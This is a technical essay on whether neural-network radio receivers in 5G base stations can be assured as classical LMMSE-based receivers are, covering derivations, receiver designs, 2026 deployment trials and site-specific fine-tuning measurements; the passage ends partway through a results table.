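# Assurance when learned components replace analytically understood algorithms: the case of neural wireless receivers

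## What a radio receiver does and where neural networks replace it

A radio receiver recovers data from a signal that arrives weak, distorted and mixed with noise. In a mobile network, the base station does this for many phones at once. For decades, engineers have built its receiver from steps they derived by hand from a mathematical model of the radio channel. They can use the same mathematics to predict how well the receiver will perform, as long as the model holds. In recent years, researchers have trained neural networks on examples to do the same work. Some of these networks lose fewer data blocks than the hand-derived receivers in common use, but engineers have no such derivation from which to predict their performance.

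An operator who makes that exchange gives up some assurance, meaning a justified argument, with stated premises, that a component will perform within stated limits. The same problem arises wherever a trained component replaces an algorithm that engineers understand analytically. The receiver in a 5G base station is a good test case because the old and new versions take the same input and produce the same kind of output, so engineers can compare them directly. It is also a demanding case because an operator may retrain the neural network for each site after the equipment has passed its approval tests.

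### One slot, from the antenna to checked data

5G sends data in a grid. The transmitter divides its band into narrow frequency channels called subcarriers, and time into short intervals called symbols. Fourteen symbols make a slot, which lasts half a millisecond at a subcarrier spacing of 30 kHz, common in mid-band networks. A 100 MHz carrier at that spacing has 273 resource blocks of twelve subcarriers each (Shafi, Xu and colleagues, *Has The Physical Layer Matured?*, 2026), which makes 45,864 cells in every slot. Each cell, or resource element, holds one complex number (an amplitude and a phase) that the transmitter picks from a fixed set of points called the constellation. The simplest constellation in wide use, QPSK, has four points and carries two bits per element. 16-QAM carries four bits and 64-QAM six.

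On the uplink, from phone to base station, the standard model of what happens to one such number x is

y = h·x + n

where y is what the base station's antenna picks up, h is the channel (a complex number that shrinks x and rotates its phase) and n is random noise. With several phones and several antennas, y and x become lists of numbers and h becomes a matrix, but the structure stays the same. The ratio of the power in h·x to the power in n is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. Engineers quote it in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is about a doubling and 10 dB is a factor of ten. Counting interference as noise, Shafi and colleagues put the average ratio within a cell anywhere from −6 dB at the edge to 30 dB at best.

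The base station does not know h, which varies between elements because of echoes and movement. So the phone fills some elements with pilots, symbols that the base station knows in advance (5G calls them demodulation reference signals, DMRS). Dividing the received value at a pilot by the known symbol gives h plus some noise. This is the least-squares estimate, and it is available only at pilots. The classical receiver estimates h for the other elements either by plain interpolation or with the linear minimum mean-square error (LMMSE) estimator, which uses known statistics of the channel and noise to reduce the errors. The next section gives the LMMSE formula and its guarantee.

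Equalisation then reverses the channel's effect on the signal. For one phone and one antenna, this means dividing y by the estimated h. When several phones transmit on the same elements, the equaliser must also separate their signals, and doing so too aggressively amplifies the noise. The equaliser's output points are scattered around the true constellation points.

The last step before decoding, demapping, turns each point into soft bits. A soft bit is a log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which Wiesmayr, Cammerer and colleagues (2024), in *Design of a Standard-Compliant Real-Time Neural Receiver for 5G NR*, define as

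ℓ = ln( Pr(b = 1 | y) / Pr(b = 0 | y) )

The sign of a soft bit gives the more likely value of the bit, and its size gives the confidence. A value of 2.2 means a 90% probability that the bit is 1, and −4.6 means a 99% probability that it is 0. In the simplest case, where one bit is sent as x = +1 or x = −1, the soft bit is four times the real part of h*·y, divided by the noise power (h* is the complex conjugate of h). A receiver that estimates the noise power at half its true value therefore doubles every soft bit, which leaves the signs unchanged but overstates the confidence.

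Before sending a block of data, the phone appends a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short string of bits computed from the data. It then encodes the whole with a low-density parity-check code, which adds redundant bits tied to the data by many small parity equations. The base station's decoder starts from the soft bits and revises them repeatedly until the equations hold or it reaches its limit on attempts. It gives more weight to bits with higher confidence, so confidences on the wrong scale harm decoding. Wiesmayr and colleagues describe a classical example in which a demapper built for a larger constellation than the one in use produces soft bits with the correct signs but the wrong magnitudes. Without a correction, the decoder's performance can degrade severely.

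After decoding, the base station recomputes the CRC. Large blocks in 5G carry a 24-bit CRC, which a randomly corrupted block passes about once in 17 million times. If the check fails, the base station has the phone resend the block, usually with a different selection of redundant bits, and adds the new soft bits to the stored ones before decoding again. An overconfident wrong value from the first attempt therefore also harms the second.

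The block error rate (BLER) is the fraction of blocks that fail. It falls steeply as SNR rises, so engineers usually compare two receivers by the SNR each needs to reach a fixed BLER. A receiver that needs 1 dB less reaches the same BLER with about a fifth less signal power.

Link adaptation sets the data rate. For each transmission, the base station chooses a constellation and an amount of redundancy, together called the modulation and coding scheme. Too low a rate wastes capacity and too high a rate causes retransmissions, so base stations usually aim for a BLER of about 10% on the first attempt. A simple control loop reaches this target by lowering its estimate of the link's quality by one step after each failed block and raising it by a ninth of that step after each success. These adjustments balance when one block in ten fails.

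BLER on a live network is therefore a poor gauge of the receiver. If the receiver gets worse, the loop moves to lower rates and the BLER drifts back to 10%. The loss appears as lower throughput, which is easy to attribute to a busy cell or a bad location.

### What a neural receiver takes in and gives out

DeepRx, published in 2021 by Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen of Nokia Bell Labs, became the model for later neural receivers. Its input is the received grid for a whole slot, along with the pilots and a raw channel estimate computed from them. A deep stack of convolutional layers, whose filters slide across time and frequency as an image-recognition network's filters slide across pixels, converts this input into soft bits for every data element. The single network performs channel estimation, equalisation and demapping, and no part of it need correspond to any of those three steps.

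The receiver of Wiesmayr and colleagues, from NVIDIA and ETH Zurich, extends the idea to several phones transmitting at once. It starts from three inputs:

- the whole received grid;
- for each element, its distance to the nearest pilots;
- for each phone, a least-squares channel estimate.

A small convolutional network condenses these into a state, a list of 56 numbers for each phone at each element. The receiver then updates the states over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a small network computes a message from each phone's state, and a convolutional network updates each state using the sum of the other phones' messages. The receiver uses these messages to deal with interference between phones, and because it sums them, it can handle any number of phones. A final layer computes the soft bits from the states.

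An earlier NVIDIA prototype of the same general design had 700,000 trainable weights. NVIDIA's *Towards Environment-specific Base Stations* explains that engineers trained it on four resource blocks and ran it on 217, without retraining it when phones joined or left.

Wiesmayr and colleagues generate synthetic slots from a 3GPP channel model of a dense city (3GPP is the body that writes mobile network standards), with random data, a random number of phones and a random SNR. They then train the network to reduce the binary cross-entropy between its outputs and the bits that were sent. Averaged over the training data, this penalty is smallest when each output equals the true log-odds of its bit, so a well-trained network's soft bits should have the right size as well as the right sign. But nothing in the procedure constrains the outputs on channels unlike those in the training data.

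The network also gives engineers little to inspect between input and output, compared with a classical receiver. The NVIDIA design is a partial exception because a second output layer produces a refined channel estimate from the same states. Wiesmayr and colleagues added this layer because it made training converge better, but it also gives engineers one physical quantity they can check. Its estimates are more accurate than the least-squares estimates the network receives as input.

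In simulations with two phones and four base-station antennas, the networks of Wiesmayr and colleagues performed nearly as well as a strong classical receiver that combines LMMSE channel estimation with K-Best detection, a search that keeps the 64 most promising candidates at each step. NVIDIA and the test-equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz also ran the earlier prototype on real radio hardware with an emulated channel. The measured error rates closely matched the simulated ones, and the network performed nearly as well as a maximum-likelihood receiver that is too complex for practical use.

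Neural receivers comfortably outperform the simple classical baseline, least-squares estimation with an LMMSE equaliser. Compared with more computationally demanding classical methods, they mostly offer similar accuracy with less computation. For this kind of reason, Shafi and colleagues ask that neural receivers be judged against strong model-based baselines, and on robustness and complexity as well as performance gains.

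### Degrees of replacement

Neural receivers differ in how much of the chain the network takes over. The smallest change keeps the classical receiver and adds a network that cleans up the channel estimate before the equaliser uses it. Another option replaces only the demapper with a network, which takes equalised points and returns soft bits. DeepRx and the NVIDIA design replace everything between the pilots and the soft bits, although the NVIDIA network starts from a least-squares estimate. Some schemes also train the transmitter, for instance to send learned constellations. These are incompatible with 5G phones, because the standard fixes what a phone transmits. A neural receiver can go into a 5G network because the standard leaves the design of the base station's receiver to the manufacturer.

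In all the 5G-compatible designs described here, the standard decoder and the CRC stay outside the network. If the network's output is badly wrong, the check nearly always fails and the block is retransmitted. This reduces capacity and adds delay, but corrupted data is seldom passed to higher layers as valid. The receiver gets the CRC result only after decoding the block, and a failed check alone does not show whether the channel was too poor or the network was at fault. A later section covers using the CRC to choose between two receivers.

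### Why engineers want it, and the time limit

The model y = h·x + n omits, among other things, the distortion that a phone's power amplifier adds to strong signals. This distortion matters at the edge of a cell, where a phone has to transmit as strongly as it can. A neural network trained on distorted signals can learn to allow for the distortion without an equation for it. Nokia and Rohde & Schwarz built a receiver this way for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and expect it to improve uplink coverage substantially, according to Electronics Media's *Nokia and Rohde & Schwarz collaborate on AI-powered 6G receiver*.

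Pilots also take up elements that could otherwise carry data. In Wiesmayr and colleagues' setup, two of the fourteen symbols in a slot hold pilots, up to a seventh of the grid. A neural network can work with fewer pilots because it also uses the data elements. The phone must have sent one of the constellation's points in each of them, which limits what the channel could have done. Classical receivers can also use this information by alternating between estimation and detection, but this takes a lot of computation.

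The third attraction is adaptation, which causes the most trouble for assurance. Radio conditions differ by site. A mast beside a motorway serves fast-moving phones, while one inside a building serves slow-moving phones with short echoes. NVIDIA's engineers envisage base stations that retrain during quiet hours and improve after deployment through new weights alone. Wiesmayr and colleagues more modestly propose retraining periodically, or just once, on a small dataset that the receiver collects in normal operation.

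A base station must process each slot quickly, because the next is already arriving and the phone is waiting for a reply on whether to resend its data. Wiesmayr and colleagues set a limit of 1 ms on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They could not gain speed by processing several slots together, since waiting for them would add delay. The number of arithmetic operations was a poor predictor of running time, so they measured it on the processor and rebuilt the slow parts. To fit the limit, they cut the network from eight rounds of processing to two, and from 440,000 weights to 140,000. The smaller network lost less than 0.7 dB of SNR for the two smaller constellations. For 64-QAM the loss was larger, and they did not use it there.

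A small network has less capacity to handle every kind of channel. Wiesmayr and colleagues suggest compensating by fine-tuning it to the site, but acknowledge that this may make it less robust to unforeseen conditions. The time limit thus pushes designers towards small, site-tuned networks, whose behaviour at other sites is the hardest to assure. A later section discusses how much site training helps and how to tell.

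### Deployment in late 2026

The label "AI-RAN" is loose, and press coverage of it can give the impression that neural receivers are already in wide use. (RAN is the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that communicates with phones.) The label can mean only that radio software and unrelated AI jobs share a processor, as in a T-Mobile US demonstration that NVIDIA has publicised.

Most of the live trials whose vendors have described the technology used learned link adaptation. Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* describes a July 2026 test in Madrid of Ericsson's "AI-native Scheduler for Link Adaptation", which the companies announced as Europe's first such trial on a live commercial network. T-Mobile US has tried the same product on a large scale, with a neural network predicting how radio conditions will change, and Ericsson (2026)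 claims performance gains of up to 15% there. Telecoms Chamber's *Ericsson and SoftBank Demonstrate AI-Powered 5G Network Gains in Japan* reports that the two companies found up to 25% more spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of spectrum), but about 10% on average across the locations they tested. Blackman's *AI-RAN gets real* (2026) reports that the Australian operator Optus claims live gains with Ericsson in link adaptation and in predicting and compensating for coverage.

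When a network that picks data rates chooses badly, a block fails or a little capacity is wasted, but a receiver with a known derivation still processes the signal. In a neural receiver, every bit passes through the network. Ericsson's chief technology officer estimated in November 2026 that about 60,000 nodes run AI-RAN, with gains of 20–25%, while the trade publication Light Reading put the gain from learned link adaptation at around 10% across 60,000 base stations. IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* reports both figures, and its author found no Ericsson document that reconciles them. Whichever figure is right, field experience with learned link adaptation is weak evidence about neural receivers.

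Nokia's trials are harder to classify. Its October 2026 deployment with O2 at London Paddington raised spectral efficiency by about 20%, according to O2. Jackson (2026), in *O2 UK trial Nokia's AI-powered radio access network*, describes the technology as predictive AI that allocates radio resources according to demand and conditions, and mentions no neural receiver. T-Mobile US also completed a live AI-RAN call with Nokia and NVIDIA that month, and the Finnish operator Elisa completed a field trial. Both are listed in IEEE Techblog's *Orange’s OpenTech 2026 Highlights the AI-RAN Silicon Divide and TCO Reality Check*, a secondary source drafted with AI assistance. It does not name the learned functions involved, so either could have included a neural receiver.

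IEEE Techblog also reports that Orange in France includes neural receivers in its proof-of-concept work with Nokia and NVIDIA. This is the clearest sign of the receivers moving towards a network, but none of these accounts describes one on a live commercial network.

Vendors' targets are much higher than this. In July 2026 Nokia said that its AI-RAN platform had shown spectral-efficiency gains of more than 20% and was on track for 50% by 2027 and more than 100% by 2028. These figures are for the whole platform, and a better receiver could supply only part of the gains. Shafi and colleagues, one of whom works at Nokia, conclude that refining a single link typically brings bounded gains and that using more antennas is the larger opportunity. IEEE Techblog notes that in a study Nokia commissioned, even the 50% gain is a best case that requires conditions such as a heavily loaded cell with many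 phones in clearly different directions.

*Nokia's 2x spectral efficiency bet meets Orange reality* (de Looper, 2026) reports that Orange accepts the premise but first wants to see consistent gains in a live network. Such evidence may come soon. Nokia plans pilot deployments at the end of 2026 and commercial sales in 2027. Deutsche Telekom also intends to move learned uplink channel estimation, the mildest degree of replacement, from the laboratory to the field in 2027.

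## The performance guarantee of a hand-derived receiver

An analytic guarantee is a performance figure, or a bound on one, that engineers derive mathematically from stated assumptions about the input. It has the form "if the input has these properties, the average error is this large". The derivation does not establish that the channel at a particular mast has those properties, so assurance also requires checking this by measurement.

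In a classical receiver, the standard example is the LMMSE channel estimator. For a single pilot, the whole derivation takes a few lines.

### One pilot

At a pilot, the least-squares estimate is z = h + e, the channel plus noise. Over many slots, h averages to zero and has average power r. The noise has variance s and is uncorrelated with h. The receiver multiplies z by a fixed weight w and uses the result as its estimate of h. With w = 1, this is the raw pilot estimate. A smaller weight suppresses noise but shrinks the channel along with it. The average squared error is

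J(w) = (1 − w)²·r + w²·s

The first term is the part of the channel that the weight removes, and the second is the noise that gets through. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and its error:

w = r / (r + s), J = r·s / (r + s)

With r = 1 and s = 0.1, an SNR of 10 dB, the weight is 0.909 and the error is 0.091. The error of the raw estimate is s, or 0.1, so with one pilot the improvement is only 9%.

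These figures rest on three premises:

- The system is linear: the received pilot is the channel times the known symbol, plus noise that is uncorrelated with the channel.
- The engineers know the second-order statistics of the channel. Here that means the single number r.
- They also know the noise variance s.

The listed premises do not include a Gaussian distribution, so the average squared error is 0.091 for any distribution of h with average power 1. If h and the noise are also Gaussian, the LMMSE estimator is the best of all estimators, not only the linear ones, and engineers can calculate how often large errors occur. In the example, one estimate in a hundred has a squared error above 0.42. Without the Gaussian premise, engineers can say only that at most one estimate in ten has a squared error above ten times the average. The basic guarantee covers an average over many slots, and the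 error in any one slot can be much larger.

### When a premise is false

Suppose the engineers wrongly set r to 0.1 when the true value is 1. The weight becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, and the error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.275. This is three times the figure they expected and nearly three times the error of the raw estimate, which uses no statistics.

Engineers can calculate the effect of a wrong assumption before they install the receiver. For any weight w, the error is the optimum plus a penalty, (w − w*)²·(r + s), where w* is the best weight. The LMMSE estimator therefore does worse than the raw estimate only if the assumed channel power is below (r − s)/2, which is 0.45 in the example. Guessing too high does little harm. An assumed r of 10 gives an error of 0.098, still slightly better than the raw estimate. Only the ratio of the assumed r to the assumed s affects the weight, so overestimating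 the noise tenfold has the same effect as underestimating the channel tenfold.

The same formula gives the error at other noise levels:

| SNR | Raw pilot estimate | LMMSE, correct r = 1 | LMMSE, r wrongly set to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.835 |
| 10 dB | 0.100 | 0.0909 | 0.275 |
| 20 dB | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0165 |
| 30 dB | 0.00100 | 0.000999 | 0.00108 |

By 30 dB the mistake hardly matters, because with so little noise the weight is close to 1 whatever r the engineers chose.

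Hu, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for MIMO Channel Estimation*, derived this penalty for LMMSE and then tested a small neural network under the equivalent mismatch, training it on 20,000 simulated pilot observations and testing it on channels with a different power. When the training channels had twice the true power, the network's error coincided with that of an LMMSE estimator set to the same wrong power, and both matched the formula. When the training channels had a fifth of the true power, the LMMSE estimator performed badly, but its error still matched the formula and fell as the SNR rose. The network's error was larger than the LMMSE estimator's and bore no relation to the SNR.

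Their explanation is that a network of this type is a patchwork of linear functions, each applying to one region of the input. Training fits only the functions whose regions contain training examples. A channel much stronger than any in the training data falls outside those regions, so the network's output for it is arbitrary. The LMMSE weight, by contrast, is the same for every input.

This was a small network on the simplest possible channel, and engineers can prevent this failure by training on a wider range of powers or by rescaling the input. Hu and colleagues argue that, with enough data from a linear Gaussian channel, the network converges to the LMMSE estimator. They could not calculate the network's error outside its training data, whereas they could for the LMMSE estimator.

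### A whole slot of pilots

A real receiver combines many pilots to estimate the channel at every element of the grid. The scalar r becomes a set of covariance matrices, which record how strongly the channel at one element is correlated with the channel at another:

ĥ = R_hp (R_pp + s·I)⁻¹ z

Here z is the list of raw pilot estimates, R_pp holds the covariances among the pilot positions, R_hp those between every element and the pilots, and I is the identity matrix. With one pilot, this reduces to r/(r + s). The error also has a matrix form:

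C = R_hh − R_hp (R_pp + s·I)⁻¹ R_ph

where R_hh holds the covariances among all the elements and R_ph is the conjugate transpose of R_hp. The diagonal of C gives the expected squared error at each element. The received signal does not appear in it, so engineers can calculate the error before anyone transmits. *LMMSE-Optimal Pilot Pattern Design Based on Covariance Matrix Approximation* (2025) and the later *Optimal Pilot Pattern Design for LMMSE Channel Estimation in OFDM Systems* (2026) both use this property to choose where in the grid the pilots should go.

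LMMSE gains most from combining pilots. If the channel is identical at twelve pilots, the error in the running example falls from 0.091 to 0.0083. But this result depends on a stronger premise, that the channel really is the same at all twelve. If the receiver combines two pilots as though their channels were identical when they are in fact unrelated, as can happen when a phone moves quickly, the error is 0.55, six times what it would be with one pilot. Reducing the noise barely helps, because the error would be 0.5 even with no noise. The effect of an error in the assumed power, by contrast, fades as the SNR rises.

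Ha, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning MMSE Filters for OFDM Channel Estimation*, measured the effect in simulation on a grid of 72 subcarriers and 14 symbols. They calculated an LMMSE filter from the average statistics of 36,000 simulated slots and applied it unchanged to the next 4,000. They compared it with an "oracle" filter recalculated for each slot from its true channel, which no real receiver could do. At 35 dB, the fixed filter's error was 4.5 times the oracle's for a phone moving at 40 km/h in a semi-urban area and more than 23 times the oracle's for a phone on a train at 350 km/h.

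They also prove that the error of any fixed linear filter equals the optimal filter's error plus a penalty, which is the matrix version of (w − w*)²·(r + s). For a filter built from wrong covariances, the penalty has an upper bound proportional to the square of the covariance error, so halving that error cuts the bound to a quarter. The result applies however the engineers obtained the filter, including by training a network to produce it, which a later section covers.

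Engineers rarely know the covariances exactly, but they can choose wrong ones that do little harm. In *Channel estimation in the uplink of an OFDM system*, van de Beek, Edfors and colleagues (1996) gave the error covariance for any linear weighting of the pilots, whatever the true channel. They then designed an estimator for a pessimistic channel, with fast movement and equally strong echoes spread over the longest delay the system tolerates. Such a channel has little correlation between elements, so the estimator relies less on distant pilots. Designing for it is the matrix equivalent of guessing r too high. The estimator lost little performance when they applied it to a slower channel with echoes that weaken with delay.

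### What the derivation supplies

The derivation gives engineers five separate things, and a neural receiver might recover some of them without the others.

1. They get a number, such as 0.091 at 10 dB, without simulating a single slot. A base station can also calculate it in operation. *When 5G MIMO Scaling Breaks* (2026) describes how a base station could work out the error covariance of its own channel estimate from long-term statistics. It could then treat the link quality as a distribution and choose a data rate that keeps the probability of failure below a target.

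2. They get the conditions for that number. There are only a few, and each concerns a physical quantity, such as the noise power or the correlation between neighbouring subcarriers. Engineers can measure these at a site without running the receiver.

3. They can calculate the effect of violating a condition, as with the 0.275.

4. They know how the error should change with SNR. With correct statistics it falls steadily as the noise falls, and with wrong correlations it levels off. If it grew as the signal got stronger, the cause would probably lie outside the linear model, for instance in an amplifier that distorts strong signals.

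5. When something fails, they have a place to look. *Site Geometry and Calibration Uncertainties in Digital Twin-enabled Channel Estimation* (2026) examines an estimator that takes the main directions of the channel from a computer model of the site. The analysis splits the error into the part of the channel that lies outside those directions and the noise that the estimator lets through. If the model supplies too many directions, the noise term grows, and if it misses some, the other term does. Engineers who know which term has grown know which part of the site model to correct.

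### The receiver with perfect channel knowledge

Simulations of receivers usually include a reference receiver that no one could build, because its equaliser uses the true channel h. The simulator can supply h because it generated the channel. The gap between a real receiver's curve and the reference curve is the performance lost by not knowing the channel.

In the scalar example, the channel estimation error acts on the data like extra noise, so the effective signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is about (r − J)/(s + J). At an SNR of 10 dB, one pilot gives an effective SNR of 6.8 dB, a loss of 3.2 dB. With twelve pilots on a constant channel, the loss is only 0.4 dB, and a better channel estimator, learned or classical, could recover at most that much.

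*Dual-Purpose SSB Design for Joint Time-Frequency Synchronization Using Relocated DMRS* (2026) proposes moving some pilots in a 5G broadcast signal to make synchronisation easier. Its reference curve, which assumes perfect channel knowledge, shows detection performance without channel-estimation errors. The curves for least-squares and LMMSE estimation show the performance loss from the new pilot layout.

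Engineers can also use the reference to locate a problem. In simulations reported by Shafi and colleagues, an LMMSE equaliser with perfect channel knowledge performs almost identically at 10, 50 and 100 metres per second, so speed harms this receiver only through the channel estimate. The simple least-squares receiver collapses at the highest speed, as a later section describes, while the neural receiver stays close to the reference.

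A receiver's performance with perfect channel knowledge is a limit only for receivers whose other steps are the same. When several phones transmit on the same elements, the LMMSE equaliser is not optimal, and a better detector with the same channel knowledge would lose fewer blocks. A neural receiver could therefore beat the usual reference curve. The stricter limit comes from a detector that weighs every combination of symbols the phones might have sent. For four phones using 64-QAM, that is 16.8 million combinations per element, and Shafi and colleagues describe computing exact soft bits as intractable for large antenna systems.

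### How much of a real classical receiver has a guarantee

An engineer who has built a base station could fairly object that this account makes the classical receiver look better than it is. The product uses a different estimator from the one in the proof, the proof does not extend to the block error rate, and the channel does not meet the proof's conditions.

*On the Impact of Site-Specific Training for a Real-World 5G NR System* (Wiesmayr, Baytekin and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator that departs considerably from the formula. The 5G receiver has four antennas, 3,276 subcarriers and 13 usable symbols, which makes 170,352 channel values for each transmitted stream. Their full covariance matrix would have 29 billion entries. Instead of using the full matrix, the software smooths the raw estimates across antennas, then subcarriers, then symbols.

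To estimate the covariance between subcarriers, the researchers assumed that the statistics were the same across the whole band, which reduced 10.7 million numbers to 3,276. They do not expect their channels to meet the condition that would justify this assumption. The receiver also used one noise figure for the entire band. Any of these simplifications can mean that the optimality proof no longer applies. The mismatch also appeared in one of their tests on measured data, where the estimator, using covariances from a generic city model, lost more blocks than raw pilot estimates did. A later section covers this test.

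The guarantee also concerns mean squared error in the channel estimate, whereas an operator cares about lost blocks, which depend on the equaliser, the demapper and the decoder as well. Van de Beek and colleagues could convert their error covariance into a bit error rate by formula, but only for QPSK without an error-correcting code. An iterative decoder at practical block lengths has no simple closed-form error rate. Theory gives good predictions for infinitely long codes, in which the messages passed between parity equations never return to where they started, but they do return in a code of a few thousand bits.

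Engineers therefore rely on simulation. Shafi and colleagues simulate the 5G code and two candidates for 6G, with blocks of 8,448 bits, to find the SNR at which each reaches a BLER of 1%. At equal decoding effort, the better candidate needs 0.55 dB less than the 5G code, but this advantage largely disappears with many decoding iterations. Nobody derived either result from the codes' equations. Decoders also use simplified update rules with scaling factors, which engineers usually tune by simulation, much as they tune a neural network's settings.

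The channel may also differ from the assumed model. Hu and colleagues simulated a distorting amplifier, which breaks the linearity premise. The ideal estimator had no formula in this case, so they approximated it with 20 million random trials. At high SNR, their neural network came very close to the ideal, while the LMMSE estimator was significantly worse. Shafi and colleagues argue more generally that the gap between the assumed model and the physical channel can matter more than optimality within the model.

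The objection is valid against any claim that classical receivers are proven and neural ones are not. No one has an analytic guarantee for the block error rate of a complete 5G receiver of either kind. Classical base stations also go into service based on simulations and laboratory tests.

However, part of the objection applies equally to both kinds of receiver, because the neural receivers described in the previous section keep the standard decoder and so also lack a formula for decoding. The receivers differ in the soft bits they pass to the decoder. For the classical receiver, engineers can at least trace errors in those soft bits back to a channel estimate whose error they can calculate.

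Engineers also learn more from simulating a classical receiver. Its channel estimator depends on a few physical quantities, chiefly the SNR, the spread of echo delays, the phone's speed and the correlation between antennas, so they can simulate a range of each. If they have results at 10 and 20 dB, the formulas give them reason to expect nothing unusual at 15 dB and some idea of what will happen at 25 dB. This doesn't prove how many blocks will be lost, and poor programming or a badly chosen threshold can still cause unexpected behaviour. But for a neural receiver with 140,000 weights, engineers have no comparable basis for predicting performance between or beyond the tested conditions, except the observation that networks usually behave smoothly near their training data.

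Engineers can also calculate the effect of a false premise, as long as the system stays linear. The penalty formula of Ha and colleagues holds for any size of covariance error, and it applies to filters built with shortcuts, provided that the filter is linear and fixed. The formula no longer applies if an amplifier distorts the signal. Even then, engineers know which premise has failed, and that the error is likely to show at high SNR, where noise no longer hides it.

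The number itself is the weakest part of the guarantee. In the high-speed train example, the statistics drifted, and an operator who quoted the ideal figure for a fixed filter would have been wrong by a factor of more than 23. To use the number responsibly, an operator has to keep checking the noise power and channel correlations at the site. The operator can do this because both quantities appear in the derivation. Training a neural receiver produces no such list of quantities to check, so its operator has to start with the error rates themselves.

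## What error rates measured at one site show

Counting the blocks a neural receiver loses on real signals gives an error rate that is reliable for the slots tested. How well that rate holds for other slots depends on how closely they resemble the tested ones, and tuning the network to its site makes this harder to judge.

In site-specific fine-tuning, engineers take a network trained on a wide range of simulated channels and continue training it on data from one deployment site, either measured there or simulated from a model of the site. The weights adapt to the site's walls, usual speeds and radio hardware. If conditions later change, or if engineers copy the weights to another mast, the channels in service differ statistically from those in the training data, which is called distribution shift.

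In *Learning During Detection*, Obeed and Jian (2026) simulated a neural receiver at Huawei's Canadian laboratory. The network had trained on 20 million examples, and on channels like those in its training data it performed close to an LMMSE receiver with perfect channel knowledge. Its bit error rate rose sharply, especially at high SNR, when they raised the delay spread, which measures how widely the echoes are scattered in time, to between 400 and 410 ns.

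A measured error rate is evidence about one set of weights on one population of slots. Suppose a receiver loses 50 of 1,000 test blocks. If those blocks are an independent random sample of the traffic it will carry, its long-run error rate is between about 3.7% and 6.5%, with 95% confidence. Field tests seldom meet that condition. Slots recorded during one walk through a building resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. Next month's traffic may also differ from last month's.

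### Fine-tuning on measured 5G signals

In March 2026, Baytekin, Wiesmayr and colleagues at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA published *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements*, reporting what they describe as the first demonstration of site-specific fine-tuning on real measurements. They used a standard-compliant 5G testbed and ordinary phones. They carried a Samsung Galaxy S23 and an iPhone 14 Pro around a small laboratory and a large office floor, and flew an iPhone 16e outdoors on a drone at up to 15 m/s.

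A classical receiver, the "MMSE reference receiver", decoded the signals live. It was the strongest receiver in NVIDIA's base-station software, so it is harder to beat than the least-squares baseline in many papers. The researchers set the phones' power so that this receiver would fail to decode 5–10% of blocks, because a network learns little from slots that are easy to decode.

To train the network, the researchers needed to know which bits each phone had sent. For a block that decoded correctly, they could get these from the decoded data. For a block that failed, they followed the retransmissions until one succeeded. A retransmission carries the same data, so they could encode that data again with the settings of the first attempt to reconstruct the exact bits the phone had originally sent. This let them train on slots that the classical receiver had failed to decode.

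The training data came from 7,500 recorded slots, split into pieces four resource blocks wide, which gave about 510,000 examples. The training slots came from the Galaxy and the test slots from the iPhone. Fine-tuning roughly halved the network's block error rate. The small version, with two rounds of processing, then matched the reference receiver, and the eight-round version beat it in all three settings. Weights tuned in the laboratory also helped on the office floor and with the drone.

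The researchers then added artificial noise to the recordings to measure how much fine-tuning reduced the SNR the networks needed. To reach a 25% error rate, the tuned two-round network needed 1.26 dB less than the untuned one, or about a quarter less signal power. For the eight-round network, the reduction was 1.05 dB.

The test on a second phone checked whether the network had learned the quirks of one transmitter. The error rates on the two phones were similar, but both have Qualcomm modems, of successive generations, so the result is weaker evidence about phones with another manufacturer's modem.

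### How the researchers counted errors

Baytekin and colleagues measure the "dataset BLER", the fraction of blocks that a receiver loses on a fixed set of recorded slots. Because each receiver processes the same signals, link adaptation does not mask differences between receivers as it can on a live network.

The recordings reflect the reference receiver that was running at the time, because link adaptation chose each slot's data rate to suit it. If a better receiver were in live service, the base station would choose higher rates, and the receiver would face slots that are not in the recordings. The study is also limited to 16-QAM.

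The make-up of the test set matters more. It contains 900 slots that the reference receiver decoded and 100 that it lost, so the reference scores about 10% by construction. For any other receiver,

dataset BLER = 0.9·a + 0.1·b

where a is the fraction it loses among the blocks that the reference decoded, and b the fraction it loses among the blocks that the reference lost. Take an invented receiver with a = 1% and b = 40%. It scores 4.9%, about half the reference's rate. Now keep a and b the same, and let the reference lose only 2% of blocks, as it might on a better link. The new receiver scores 1.78%, an improvement of about a tenth. If the reference lost 1%, the new receiver would score 1.39% and be the worse of the two.

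These figures are only illustrative, because in practice a and b would also change with the conditions. They show why "halves the error rate" describes performance on a particular mixture of hard and easy slots. Two receivers may each decode blocks that the other loses, and which one has the lower error rate then depends on how many of each kind the test contains.

The hardest slots may be missing from the data altogether. A block that fails on every attempt has no successful retransmission to supply its bits, so it has no label and cannot be used in training. The test slots come from the same recordings, so such blocks are probably missing there too. They are rare on a healthy link, but they occur when a phone is about to lose its connection, which is when an assurance argument most needs evidence.

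The SNR gains were measured by adding noise to a recording. This can only lower the SNR, so the curves describe conditions at or below the recorded SNR of about 7 dB. The added noise was white and Gaussian, as classical theory assumes. Interference from a neighbouring cell, for example, has structure that white noise lacks, and a network might handle it much better or much worse.

### Five positions in a corridor

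The laboratory results concern recordings. Chen, Yao and colleagues at Southeast University in Nanjing put their network into a working receive chain and measured the uplink rate over the air (*Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a … Neural Receiver*, November 2026).

The researchers scanned a corridor with radar, corrected the resulting 3D model by hand and assigned materials such as concrete, glass and metal to its surfaces. A ray tracer, which calculates the paths that radio waves take through such a model, then produced 28,671 channel records for training. The network's training data included no signals measured in the corridor. The researchers compared the network with a classical receiver, which used least-squares channel estimation and LMMSE equalisation, and with a neural receiver trained on 3GPP's standard channel models. They placed the transmitter at five positions, and only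 the first had a line of sight to the base station.

| Mean uplink rate (Mb/s) | Position 1, clear view | Position 4, round a corner | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, trained on the corridor model | 23.9 | 16.2 | 3.7 |
| Classical | 15.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
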